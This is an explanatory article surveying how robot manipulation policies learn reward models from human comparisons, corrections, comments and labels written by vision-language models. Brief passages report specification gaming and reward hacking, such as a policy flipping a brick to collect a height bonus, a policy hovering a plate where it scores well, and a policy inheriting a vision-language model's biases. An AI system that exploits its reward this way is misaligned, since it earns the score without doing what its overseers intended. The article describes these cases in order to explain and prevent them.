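# Learning reward models from human feedback on robot manipulation trajectories

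## Robot policies, rollouts and learned rewards

Learning a reward model from human feedback is a way to train robots for tasks in which people can judge performance but cannot easily score it with a formula. People watch recordings of a robot's attempts and say which are better. A program called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the program that controls the robot then learns to get high scores from the reward model. The method suits manipulation, in which robot arms and hands pick up, move and assemble things, because almost anyone can see that one attempt was clumsier than another but very few people could define "clumsy" in terms of joint angles and forces.

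A robot arm that puts a plate on a table is controlled by a *policy*, a program, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions) to its next action. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is a *rollout*. A *trajectory* is the record of the observations and actions in an attempt, in order. A *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded while a person steers the arm through the task. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper opens above the table. The robot's *embodiment* is its physical form, including its arm, hand, joints, sensors and range of actions. Embodiment matters because a two-finger gripper and a five-fingered hand need quite different actions to lay the same plate.

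A *reward* is a number attached to each step of a rollout. In *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) write a trajectory as τ = (o₀, a₀, …, o_T), where o is an observation and a is an action. They add up the rewards along it to get the return, R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy whose rollouts have the highest return on average. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that putting a plate on the table now counts for more than doing it a minute later. These definitions don't specify where the rewards come from, so somebody has to supply them.

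### Why the reward is the hard part

The simplest reward is a success label: 1 if the plate ends up where it should, 0 if not. These labels are easy to collect, but they leave out how the plate got there. A plate lowered gently and a plate dropped from ten centimetres above the table both earn a 1. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with table-setting in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A good reward for the task would cover the arrangement of the cutlery, the care taken with fragile plates, the speed of the work and the comfort of people nearby, including whether a knife points at them. When they trained a real arm to set out two plates, a cup and cutlery, the policies that relied on success labels learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. Adding successful rollouts to the training data did not raise the success rate,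 which was 65%, against 68% for plain imitation of the demonstrations. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 20 attempts per method.

A policy may also succeed too rarely to learn from its successes. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, the policy made no progress, because random movements almost never end in a stack. The same reward worked when each episode started part-way along a known solution. The policy then learned the task in every training run within a million steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. But on a real robot, a demonstrator or an already competent policy would have to bring the arm to the starting point.

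Another problem is that success labels can be less useful for training policies when a network has to predict them from video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) trained networks to score simulated episodes in different ways, then used the scores to improve policies on three tasks. Policies trained on a predicted progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on a predicted success label did clearly worse. The true signal was also binary, so the binary format alone can't explain the gap. Presumably a mistaken "yes" harms training more than a progress score of 4 out of 5 that should have been a 3.

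The obvious remedy is a formula that rewards partial progress. The brick-stacking experimenters settled on 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it three centimetres and 1 for finishing the stack, with smoothly rising terms for distance in between. Without the smooth terms, and with every episode starting from both bricks on the table, the arm learned only to grasp. Several earlier formulas had failed. With one, the arm learned a grip from which it could not stack. With another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. With a third, it just flipped the brick over, because the formula measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

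The flipped brick became a standard example of a policy that earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepMind (2020) described the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face. According to a more exact account in a comment reply on *specification gaming the flip side of ai ingenuity*, the LessWrong version of that post, the arm earned a fixed bonus once the bottom face was more than three centimetres up, and turning the brick over was the easy way to earn it. The same thing can happen with a reward that a network has learned from people. In that setting it is called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high learned reward for behaviour that those people would not approve of.

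Even a correct formula for the plate would need the height of the rim at release, the downward speed and the position of the table edge as inputs. A simulator can provide these numbers directly, but a camera provides only pixels. The brick-stacking paper notes that locating real bricks would require extra instruments. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) likewise object that most reward code written by language models assumes information about the scene that is often missing outside the laboratory.

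### Imitation and its limits

One way to avoid these problems is to train the policy without a reward. A person demonstrates the task, usually by controlling the robot remotely, and the policy learns to reproduce the person's actions. Most policies in use today are first trained this way, and it works surprisingly well.

Imitation alone does not make a robot reliable. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the blog post that accompanies the paper by Amin and colleagues, attributes this to compounding errors. A small mistake, such as closing the gripper slightly off-centre, puts the robot in a situation a little unlike any in the demonstrations. A bigger mistake is then more likely, and the errors can grow until the task fails. According to the company, getting a robot to succeed half the time is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Training the policy to copy its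 own rollouts would not help, because it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Imitation also treats every recorded action as a target, so a mediocre demonstration teaches mediocre actions, as *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) points out. If the person dropped the plate the last few centimetres, the policy will learn to do the same.

Demonstrating a task is also laborious, and it takes skills that judging a finished attempt does not. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) explain in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* that a full demonstration on a many-jointed arm must specify both the gripper's position and the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, and that these must be consistent in space and time. A hand with several fingers adds more joints to control.

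Two types of policy recur in the experiments. One is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which is built from a large network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the plate on the table") and outputs robot actions, typically a short sequence at a time. In Torne and colleagues' experiments, for example, the VLA produced 16 actions, and the robot carried out the first eight before the VLA received new images. The newest VLA that Physical Intelligence has announced by name is π0.7, from April 2026.

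A *diffusion policy* generates the next few actions by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step, guided by the current observations. This suits tasks with several good solutions. For example, if the arm could pass a cup on the left or the right, averaging the two paths would knock the cup over, but a diffusion policy can produce a path on one side. Diffusion policies overlap with VLAs, since many VLAs generate their actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A newer design, the "world action model", turns a network trained on video into a robot controller, as in Runway's *Praxis-1*.

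### The training loop

Learning from human judgements ties these pieces together in a cycle of four steps.

1. Run the current policy on the task and store the trajectories.
2. Show recordings to *raters*, the people who judge them, and collect their judgements. Usually these are *comparisons*: a rater states that one of two trajectories is better, or that neither is.
3. Fit the reward model, so that its scores agree with the judgements. Most projects rely here on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one trajectory to the other.
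4. Tune the policy so that its rollouts score higher, and go back to the first step.

Torne and colleagues follow this order, except that their first comparisons mostly come from demonstrations of mixed quality. For the table-setting task they used 100 demonstrations, 270 rollouts and 325 pairs of trajectories for people to compare, which is perhaps days of work for a small team. Amin and colleagues run a similar loop with success labels instead of comparisons. They fit a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given moment, and train the policy to favour actions that raise this prediction. Other projects go through the steps only once, on a fixed collection of recordings.

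Repeating the rounds of comparisons matters because the policy keeps changing. A reward model is reliable, at best, on behaviour similar to what raters have seen. As the policy improves or explores, it produces other kinds of attempts, and the model's scores for these are extrapolations. Liang and colleagues note that reward models in use regularly encounter failures that differ from their training data. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* describes the likely result: an inaccurate estimate of progress can lead the policy towards states that look right but are not. If the policy learns to hold the plate just above the table because this earns a high score, raters can mark those rollouts down in a new round of comparisons.

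Learning rewards from human feedback avoids some of the problems with hand-written rewards. Raters notice a dropped plate without being told to look for it, and nobody has to measure the plate's position. But the feedback takes raters' time, which Torne and colleagues list among the limitations of their own method.

### Corrections to a proposed movement

Jain and colleagues at Cornell University proposed an early version of this loop in 2013, in which the user only makes a slight improvement to what the robot is about to do, rather than demonstrating the task or scoring it. They called this coactive learning and compared it to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but anyone can click on a result that is better than the top one. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to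 a second robot and household tasks.

The robot receives a task and a description of its surroundings, x. A motion planner samples a set of possible trajectories, and the robot ranks them by a score, s(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of measured features of the trajectory y and w is a list of weights. The user either accepts the top trajectory or supplies a better one, ȳ. The weights then move towards the features of the user's version and away from those of the robot's:

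w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

If the user changes a trajectory so that the robot carries an egg carton closer to the table, the learned reward puts more weight on closeness to a surface for fragile objects. To make such preferences learnable, the Cornell group built features around pairs of object properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid, electronic) and added 75 more for the arm's posture, the object's tilt and shaking, and its distance from surfaces.

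Users could correct a trajectory in three ways. They could pick a better one from a ranked list on a screen. On Baxter, a two-armed robot, they could grip the wrist, which made the arm weightless, and move one point of the path to a better place. The other robot, PR2, has no weightless mode, so its users dragged the point on a screen.

The method has a mathematical guarantee about the gap between the best available trajectory and the proposed one, measured by the user's hidden score. If each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction α of this gap, the gap averaged over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√T). Smaller corrections therefore slow the learning without stopping it, and corrections that fall short of α add an error term. The proof assumes that the user's score is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

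To test the method, experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the learner never saw the ratings. One measure was the rating of the robot's first choice divided by the best rating available. Over 20 rounds of feedback, this averaged 0.89 on 16 grocery-checkout tasks and 0.85 on 35 household tasks. A planner with hand-coded preferences, such as keeping a glass upright, scored 0.57 and 0.44. An algorithm that received the same kind of corrections but treated each as a perfect demonstration scored 0.45 and 0.54. Treating small improvements as ideal lowered the score by more than a third on both sets of tasks.

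Five people also trained Baxter on ten tasks each. A task took them 5.5 minutes on average, with about three choices from the list and two corrections by hand, and they corrected the arm by hand more often as the tasks got harder. Their preferences differed somewhat. The scores they gave one another's results differed by 0.6 points on average from the scores they gave their own, and two of the five preferred what the others had taught. With so few people, this is only a hint about how preferences vary.

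The Cornell robots learned how much each feature mattered, but engineers still chose the features. The system also assumed complete knowledge of the objects around the arm and dealt only with the movement after the robot had grasped the object. Users found picking from a list the most convenient way to give feedback, and this is effectively a comparison. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a reward model from comparisons alone by asking people which of two short clips they preferred.

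## What people are shown and what they are asked

Most projects ask people which of two recordings is better, mainly because the question is easy to answer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it hard to demonstrate a movement or to say how much reward it deserves. A comparison requires neither, and because it doesn't depend on a fixed scale, a strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer.

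The drawback is that each answer carries very little information: at most one bit, as much as a coin toss. Suppose a rater prefers the attempt in which the plate came down slowly and on the left. The answer does not show whether the speed or the position decided it, or how strong the preference was. It takes many comparisons, over pairs that differ in different ways, to separate the two. (Torne and colleagues ask about one quality at a time instead.)

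### "Not sure", rankings and scores

Some interfaces that ask raters to compare two attempts also offer a third answer. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed raters two videos of simulated robot hands side by side and asked which looked more human-like. Raters could answer "Left", "Right" or "Not Sure". "Not Sure" is the vaguest answer because it can mean that the attempts are equally good, that each is better in its own way, or that the rater couldn't see a difference.

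Researchers treat such answers differently. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, discard the pair. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, count it as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, build the answer into their model of the rater. If d is A's score minus B's, and δ sets how large a difference must be before people notice it, then

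P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − d)) and P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

With δ = 1 and two equally good attempts, A and B, the rater picks each one 27% of the time and answers "about equal" 46% of the time. If A is better by 3, the rater picks A 88% of the time, B 2% and "about equal" 10%. In simulations, offering the "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

A ranking of three attempts contains three pairwise comparisons and carries up to 2.6 bits, since three items have six possible orders. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) collect such rankings in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. But the rater has to remember three videos and must order two of them even if they look equally good.

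A numerical score also shows how far apart two attempts are, provided a 3 means the same thing every time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, doubt that people can score robot actions reliably. A success label avoids most of this difficulty but doesn't record how the plate got there, and raters can still disagree about borderline cases, such as a plate that ends up slightly off its mat.

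### Feedback while the robot is moving

A person who is standing next to the robot, or holding a controller, can react to a particular moment. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, give the teacher a gamepad. Every step counts as good until the teacher presses a button, and then every step counts as bad until the next press. If the error is easy to fix, the teacher steers the arm for a moment instead. The button matters because some errors are too hard for an untrained person to correct, and a system that accepts only corrections would have no use for that person's opinion. (The labels here train the policy directly, without a reward model.)

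In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) compare what three kinds of feedback contribute. A demonstration outlines the whole task. A physical correction, in which the person pushes or twists the arm, gives precise information about only part of the motion. A ranking compares complete attempts. To learn from all three, Mehta and Losey assume that whatever the person did is better than nearby alternatives. The system generates slightly distorted versions of the person's movement and trains the reward model to score the original higher.

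That assumption is reasonable, but the correction is still ambiguous. Someone who pushes the arm away from a glass may also accidentally raise the arm by two centimetres, and the reward model may learn that higher is better. The correction also reveals little about the rest of the movement, which the person may have liked or may not have had time to fix.

### Comments in words

A person who says "move more slowly" names the quality they care about, which they can't do by choosing between two trajectories. To learn from such remarks, a system must first connect words with movements. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, do this by pairing each sentence with two trajectories, A and B, that differ in the way the sentence describes. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another turns the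 sentence into a list of numbers, ψ. Training makes ψ point in the direction of φ(B) − φ(A), the change from A to B.

A comment on a single trajectory then defines an imaginary improved trajectory, at φ + ψ, and the reward model learns to prefer it to the original. Yang and colleagues also use the person's choice of what to comment on. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned the speed instead, so moving away from the stove presumably matters more to them. The reward model therefore also learns to prefer φ + ψ to the points that other comments would have led to.

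Ten people tested two ways of giving feedback to a real WidowX arm, which had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by comparing two videos and 20 by typing a comment on one video, and half started with each method. Comments scored 23.9% higher than comparisons, averaged over the attributes in the survey. They also took 11.3% less time per query, including the typing, probably because people watched one video instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient and one found comparisons time-efficient, but only six found comments convenient, against eight for comparisons.

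This evidence is encouraging, but the study was small. The ratings of the robot's best trajectory fell between the fifth and tenth comments, and the experimenters could only guess why. Both methods used randomly chosen trajectories, so comparisons did not benefit from the selection methods described below. The system also needs training data before the first comment. For the spoon task, it needed 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and it can interpret only comments about objects in those data. Because training holds every ψ to about the same length, "slightly slower" and "much slower" lead to steps of about the same size.

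### Clips, whole attempts and single images

Raters who watch a whole attempt see how it ends, but their single answer covers hundreds of steps, and the learning algorithm must infer which steps mattered. Short segments take less time to watch, and each judgement applies to only a few seconds.

Segments from different stages of a task are hard to compare. Suppose the arm reaches smoothly for a plate in one clip and wobbles while lowering it in another. One rater will prefer the second clip because the task is further along, another will prefer the first because the motion is smoother, and the same rater may switch between these criteria. One remedy is to start both trajectories from the same situation. In Bıyık and Sadigh's pairs, the starting state and the behaviour of any other agents are identical, and only the robot's own actions differ.

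Ding and colleagues showed raters whole trajectories because their tasks are short, at 20 to 600 time steps, and cutting them up would have made them harder to judge. After the raters answered, the program cut each trajectory into overlapping windows of eight frames, about a third of a second each, and gave every window the whole trajectory's label. That turned 1,000 answers into 100,000 to 200,000 training examples. The examples still reflect only 1,000 separate judgements, and an awkward twitch in the middle of a preferred attempt is labelled good.

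At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues compare single images. This works when an image shows how well the task is going, for example by showing how far a drawer is open. It can't work for the plate, because a plate the robot lowered looks the same afterwards as one it dropped, unless the dropped plate broke.

### Attempts worth comparing

Comparing two nearly identical rollouts wastes the rater's time, since the answer will be a guess. Ding and colleagues found that policies trained on the same task from different random starting points tended to settle into very few behaviours, which makes such pairs more likely. So they penalised policies for choosing actions that earlier policies would probably have chosen. On the three tasks they checked, behaviour became more varied, and the success rate stayed the same on one and rose on the other two. The usual alternative, a bonus for random actions,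 lowered the success rate on all three.

The trajectories in a pair also have to differ in the quality the model is meant to learn. Liu and colleagues built their training pairs from expert trajectories, trajectories that stopped halfway through the task, and random movements. Anyone can rank these, but a model trained on them will mostly learn to recognise how much of the task is done. To learn about gentleness, it needs pairs in which the robot delivers the plate both times but sets it down harder in one.

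### What the labels cost

Ding and colleagues' raters took 10 to 20 seconds to compare two videos of simulated hands. Each round had 1,000 comparisons, or about three to six hours of work shared among five people. Tian and colleagues report that 200 rankings for a single task on a real arm took about a day. Assuming an eight-hour day, each ranking took 2.4 minutes, roughly ten times as long as one of Ding's comparisons. A ranking involves three videos instead of two, but most of the extra time presumably went to running the arm and putting the objects back.

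People who give feedback while the robot is acting don't need a separate viewing session. In Chisari and colleagues' study, teachers completed 100 episodes in about 20 minutes, although they had to pay attention the whole time.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses PEBBLE, a popular algorithm for learning from comparisons, as a baseline. In one test in simulation, PEBBLE used 25,000 comparisons for one simple task. At the pace of Ding's raters, people would have to watch videos for 70 to 140 hours to make that many. The two ways to reduce this time are to ask better questions and to have someone or something else answer them.

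### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues use *active learning* to choose which pairs of trajectories a rater compares. The system keeps a set of hypotheses about what the rater wants and shows the pair whose comparison should rule out the most hypotheses, a criterion they called volume removal.

Suppose, for example, that a rater cares about speed and gentleness, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the score of an attempt is w × speed + (1 − w) × gentleness. The system treats w as equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The rater answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The system can show the rater one of three pairs of attempts, and the table gives the chance that the rater picks the first attempt in each pair for each value of w.

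| Pair (speed, gentleness) | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | Volume removed | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) or (4, 4) | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.02 | 0 bits |
| (3, 9) or (9, 3) | 97% | 77% | 23% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.52 bits |
| Two identical attempts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The first pair is useless because every hypothesis predicts the same answer. In the second pair, one attempt is faster and the other is gentler. If the rater picks the slow, gentle attempt, the probabilities of the four hypotheses change from 25% each to 49%, 38%, 12% and 1%. The next question can then be chosen mainly to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4.

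The last row shows a flaw in the original criterion. Volume removal, as Bıyık and Sadigh use it, is the share of the probability that an answer is expected to remove, taking whichever answer removes less. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical attempts is always among the optimal choices by this measure. They concluded that the method had worked in practice only because the search usually missed the optimum and settled on a better pair. Near-identical pairs are also a problem. A robot that is unsure about a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second would split the range in half and ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

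Their replacement, *information gain*, subtracts the rater's uncertainty from the system's. It favours questions whose answer the system can't predict but the rater finds obvious. They tested it on 15 people with two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. The same calculation shows when even the best remaining question is worth less than the effort of answering it, so the system can stop asking.

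The rater has to wait while the system computes the best question. In Bıyık and Sadigh's five simulated tasks, choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question. Choosing ten at once cut this to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. The ten most informative questions tend to resemble one another, so Bıyık and Sadigh's best method starts with 200 candidates, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

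*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) starts with demonstrations, which narrow down the hypotheses about the reward before the first comparison. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour, so questions that only tell those weights apart are wasteful.

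Most of these results come from rewards with a few features that an engineer chose. When the reward is a neural network that scores images, there are too many possible reward functions to check one by one. Mehta and Losey instead train several reward networks and treat the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty that the next question should reduce.

### When raters disagree

Two raters may want different things, and better questions don't help with that. Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 comparisons in each of two simulations. In the driving task, the learned preferences were mostly similar, but one person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. In the other task, a robot tossed a ball towards two baskets, and the preferences fell into four groups. Some people wanted the green basket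 and accepted the red one as second best. Three people wanted the red one. Others preferred the green basket but would rather see the ball thrown far away than into the red one, because a far throw looked like an attempt at the green. The last group resembled the first but were unsure about balls that landed between the baskets.

The standard model of a rater treats every inconsistency as noise, so it can't represent real disagreement between raters. If half the raters want the red basket and half want the green, a single reward model fitted to all the answers will assign the baskets equal reward, even though no rater thinks they are equally good. More labels from the same people will only make this estimate more certain.

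Whether to pool people's answers depends on the task. For questions with a widely shared standard, such as whether the plate broke, pooling cancels out careless mistakes. For matters of taste, it makes more sense to fit a reward to each person, as Bıyık and Sadigh did, but then each person has to answer all the questions. The five people who trained the Cornell group's Baxter also differed somewhat, but both studies had too few people to show how common such differences are.

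### Simulated raters

In many experiments, a program with access to the ground-truth reward answers the comparisons, and no people are involved. This makes the experiments easy to repeat and the results easy to measure. Some simulated raters never make mistakes, including those in most of Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations. Others, such as Yang's, answer at random with probabilities that depend on the true reward.

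An error-free simulated rater can always tell 4.9 metres per second from 5.1. It doesn't tire or give inconsistent answers, and it rates trajectories only by its formula. Experiments with such raters can therefore show that an algorithm recovers a known reward, but they probably underestimate how many human labels it would need, and they can't show that people would like the outcome. The formula itself may also be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, and policies trained on a vision-language model's labels did better than those trained on labels from the official reward. The researchers suspect this was because the official reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

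### Labels written by vision-language models

Vision-language models can also replace the rater outside a simulator. Wang and colleagues give the model two images and a one-sentence description of the goal. The model first describes and compares the images, then uses that analysis to name the better image, or neither. Policies trained with these labels matched or beat those trained on ground-truth labels on six of seven simulated tasks. Asking for the label without the analysis led to worse policies on three of four tasks. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison gave worse results on all seven simulated tasks. In the drawer task, nearly all the scores were probably 0, so the reward model learned to output 0 for everything.

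As with people, accuracy was higher when the images differed more. The images were also easier to judge than real ones, because the simulator made the robot's arm invisible in three of the tasks. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the original code and got similar performance on two tasks but lower on a third, in which a robot pushes a football into a goal.

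*VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested how accurately several models label image pairs, using 100 pairs per task, where guessing would score 50%. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above 70% on every task, so more than a quarter of its labels could still be wrong. Newer models may well do better. Liu and colleagues trained a specialised model on simulated tasks and report 93% to 100% agreement with scripted labels on several of them, but scripted labels mostly reflect progress.

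Ghosh and colleagues combine fast labels with more reliable ones. A small network scores how well each image matches the task description, then labels a pair of segments by comparing their total scores. The program checks this label against the current reward model, keeping it if the two roughly agree and flipping it if they disagree very strongly. Pairs with disagreement between these levels go to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large vision-language model. On eight simulated manipulation tasks, this method needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle labels than PEBBLE for similar performance. The small network takes under 0.009 seconds per label, compared with about 5 seconds for a large model, but it failed when used alone.

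Replacing human raters with a vision-language model mainly sacrifices their ability to notice faults that nobody mentioned. The model judges by the sentence it is given, so if that sentence is "put the plate on the table", a dropped plate may pass. Someone has to write out the standard, as with a hand-coded reward function, but in English. The model's errors are also likely to be systematic, so collecting more labels won't average them out. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy can inherit the model's biases, and suggest examining the policy's behaviour before using it where safety matters.

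Tian and colleagues ask much less of the user, who ranks 20 sets of real videos. A reward learned from those rankings then produces the remaining labels automatically. These labels are still based on the user's own preferences, but any mistake in the 20 rankings can spread to all the automatic labels.

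## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, but a comparison provides only one judgment about two whole attempts or clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for learning per-step rewards from these comparisons, and most later projects follow it.

### From two scores to a probability

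If R(A) and R(B) are the model's scores for two attempts, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

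Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer. Suppose the model scores one attempt at setting down a plate 2.0 and another 1.2. From the difference of 0.8, the model predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers the first. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. A model that predicted 50% would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, either way.

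Each answer pushes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions. The size of the push is the gap between the model's prediction and the answer.

| Rater's answer | Loss | Push on the first score (2.0) | Push on the second score (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Second is better | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Equally good | 0.77 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

The training program multiplies these pushes by a small learning rate, so no single answer changes the model much. The network uses the same weights for every attempt, so a push on one score also moves the scores of similar attempts, which lets the model score attempts that no rater has seen.

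### Ties and wrong labels

Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, as in the last row of the table. They also let raters answer that they can't compare the two clips, and they drop those pairs. This removes some of the ambiguity of "Not Sure". Two equally gentle placements should get equal scores, but there is no reason to give equal scores to a clip of the arm reaching and a clip of it lowering a plate.

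In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a rater making a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two attempts' scores grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. If the scores are 10 apart, a single slip adds 10 to the loss, and its gradient on both scores is close to the maximum. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of choosing A from P(A) to 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05. Every answer now has a probability of at least 5%, so a slip adds at most about 3 to the loss, and when the scores are 10 apart it hardly moves them. The drawback is that a correct answer also has little effect when it contradicts a confident but wrong prediction.

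A large network can also memorise wrong labels. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the comparisons from each network and adjusted the training to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. They also trained several networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their rewards. These measures help with random labelling mistakes, but not with faults that raters consistently overlook.

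### From one label to a reward at every step

The simplest way to get a reward for each step is to score every step separately and add up the results:

R(A) = r(o₀, a₀) + r(o₁, a₁) + … 

Christiano and colleagues do this, and so do Mehta and Losey, whose network scores the state at each moment. Because every term counts equally in the sum, training pushes up the predicted reward equally for every step of the preferred clip. Suppose the gripper wobbles and then sets the plate down softly, and the rater prefers this clip to one with a hard landing. Training then pushes up the reward for the wobble as much as the reward for the soft landing. Only other comparisons, in which wobbly clips lose, can correct this. Working out which steps deserve credit is the *credit assignment* problem.

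*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the per-step rewards fitted using the plain sum with the ground-truth rewards. In a simulated box-closing task, the fitted rewards were almost flat within each clip, while the ground-truth reward varied a lot. In a task where the arm pulls out a peg, the ground-truth reward was below 0.05 for more than 40% of steps, but most of the fitted rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5.

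This happens because the loss depends only on each clip's total reward. If the preferred clip's reward is 0.08 higher at each of 50 steps, its total is 4 higher. The model then already gives the person's choice a probability of 98%, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in totals has a magnitude of only 0.02. The model can therefore predict people's choices well without identifying the moment that decided them. But a policy trained with such a model receives about the same reward whatever it does.

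Ding and colleagues instead copy the label of a whole attempt to every eight-frame window. Movements that occur equally often in preferred and rejected attempts get contradictory labels, so they should get similar scores. But the model has to predict the label from each window alone, and most windows had little effect on which attempt was preferred, so the predictions drift towards 50%. The model also can't learn anything that takes longer than a third of a second to observe, such as whether the robot needed two tries to grasp the plate. That probably matters little for these researchers, who wanted natural finger movements.

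A third option is to score each frame in the light of all the frames before it. Torne and colleagues do this with a network g, and add up its scores for the first frame, the first two frames and so on to the end:

R(A) = g(o₁) + g(o₁, o₂) + … + g(o₁, …, o_T)

(Their network also receives the name of a criterion, such as speed.) Because the reward can depend on earlier steps, a plate lying on the table can earn less if it fell there. Some tasks need this kind of memory. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used 300 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. A reward that depended only on the current step failed, presumably because it couldn't reflect how many rotations the robot had completed.

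But the label still constrains only the total score, so the score for an event can come too early or too late. In a 100-frame attempt, a mistake at frame 10 is part of the input to 91 of the scores, while the same mistake at frame 95 is part of the input to only six, so the model may penalise early mistakes more heavily. The same image can also earn different rewards depending on the frames before it, and a policy that receives only the current image has no way to distinguish these cases.

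People can also do some of the credit assignment. For *ARM* (2026), annotators labelled short intervals as progressing (+1), regressing (−1) or stagnant (0), and a model trained on these labels labelled many more trajectories. The labels show where an attempt stalled or lost progress, but not how carefully the robot acted.

Success labels have a similar problem. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes how a single reward at the end of a successful attempt credits the bad stretches along with the good ones.

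### Giving some moments more weight

A rater who sees the robot drop a plate will probably pay little attention to the two seconds before. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which the weights add up to 1. Their network, the Preference Transformer, computes each reward from the steps up to that point and each weight from the whole clip. In one clip of a simulated four-legged robot failing to get through a maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot flipped over.

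The benefit for manipulation was small. On four sets of recordings from two simulated arm tasks, policies trained with the Preference Transformer succeeded 74.7% of the time on average, against 72.8% with the plain sum and 78.6% with the benchmark's own reward. The difference was much larger in the mazes, where the scores were 49 and 20. The researchers had labelled the comparisons themselves. They used the weights only to fit the reward function, and trained the policies to maximise the unweighted total of the rewards.

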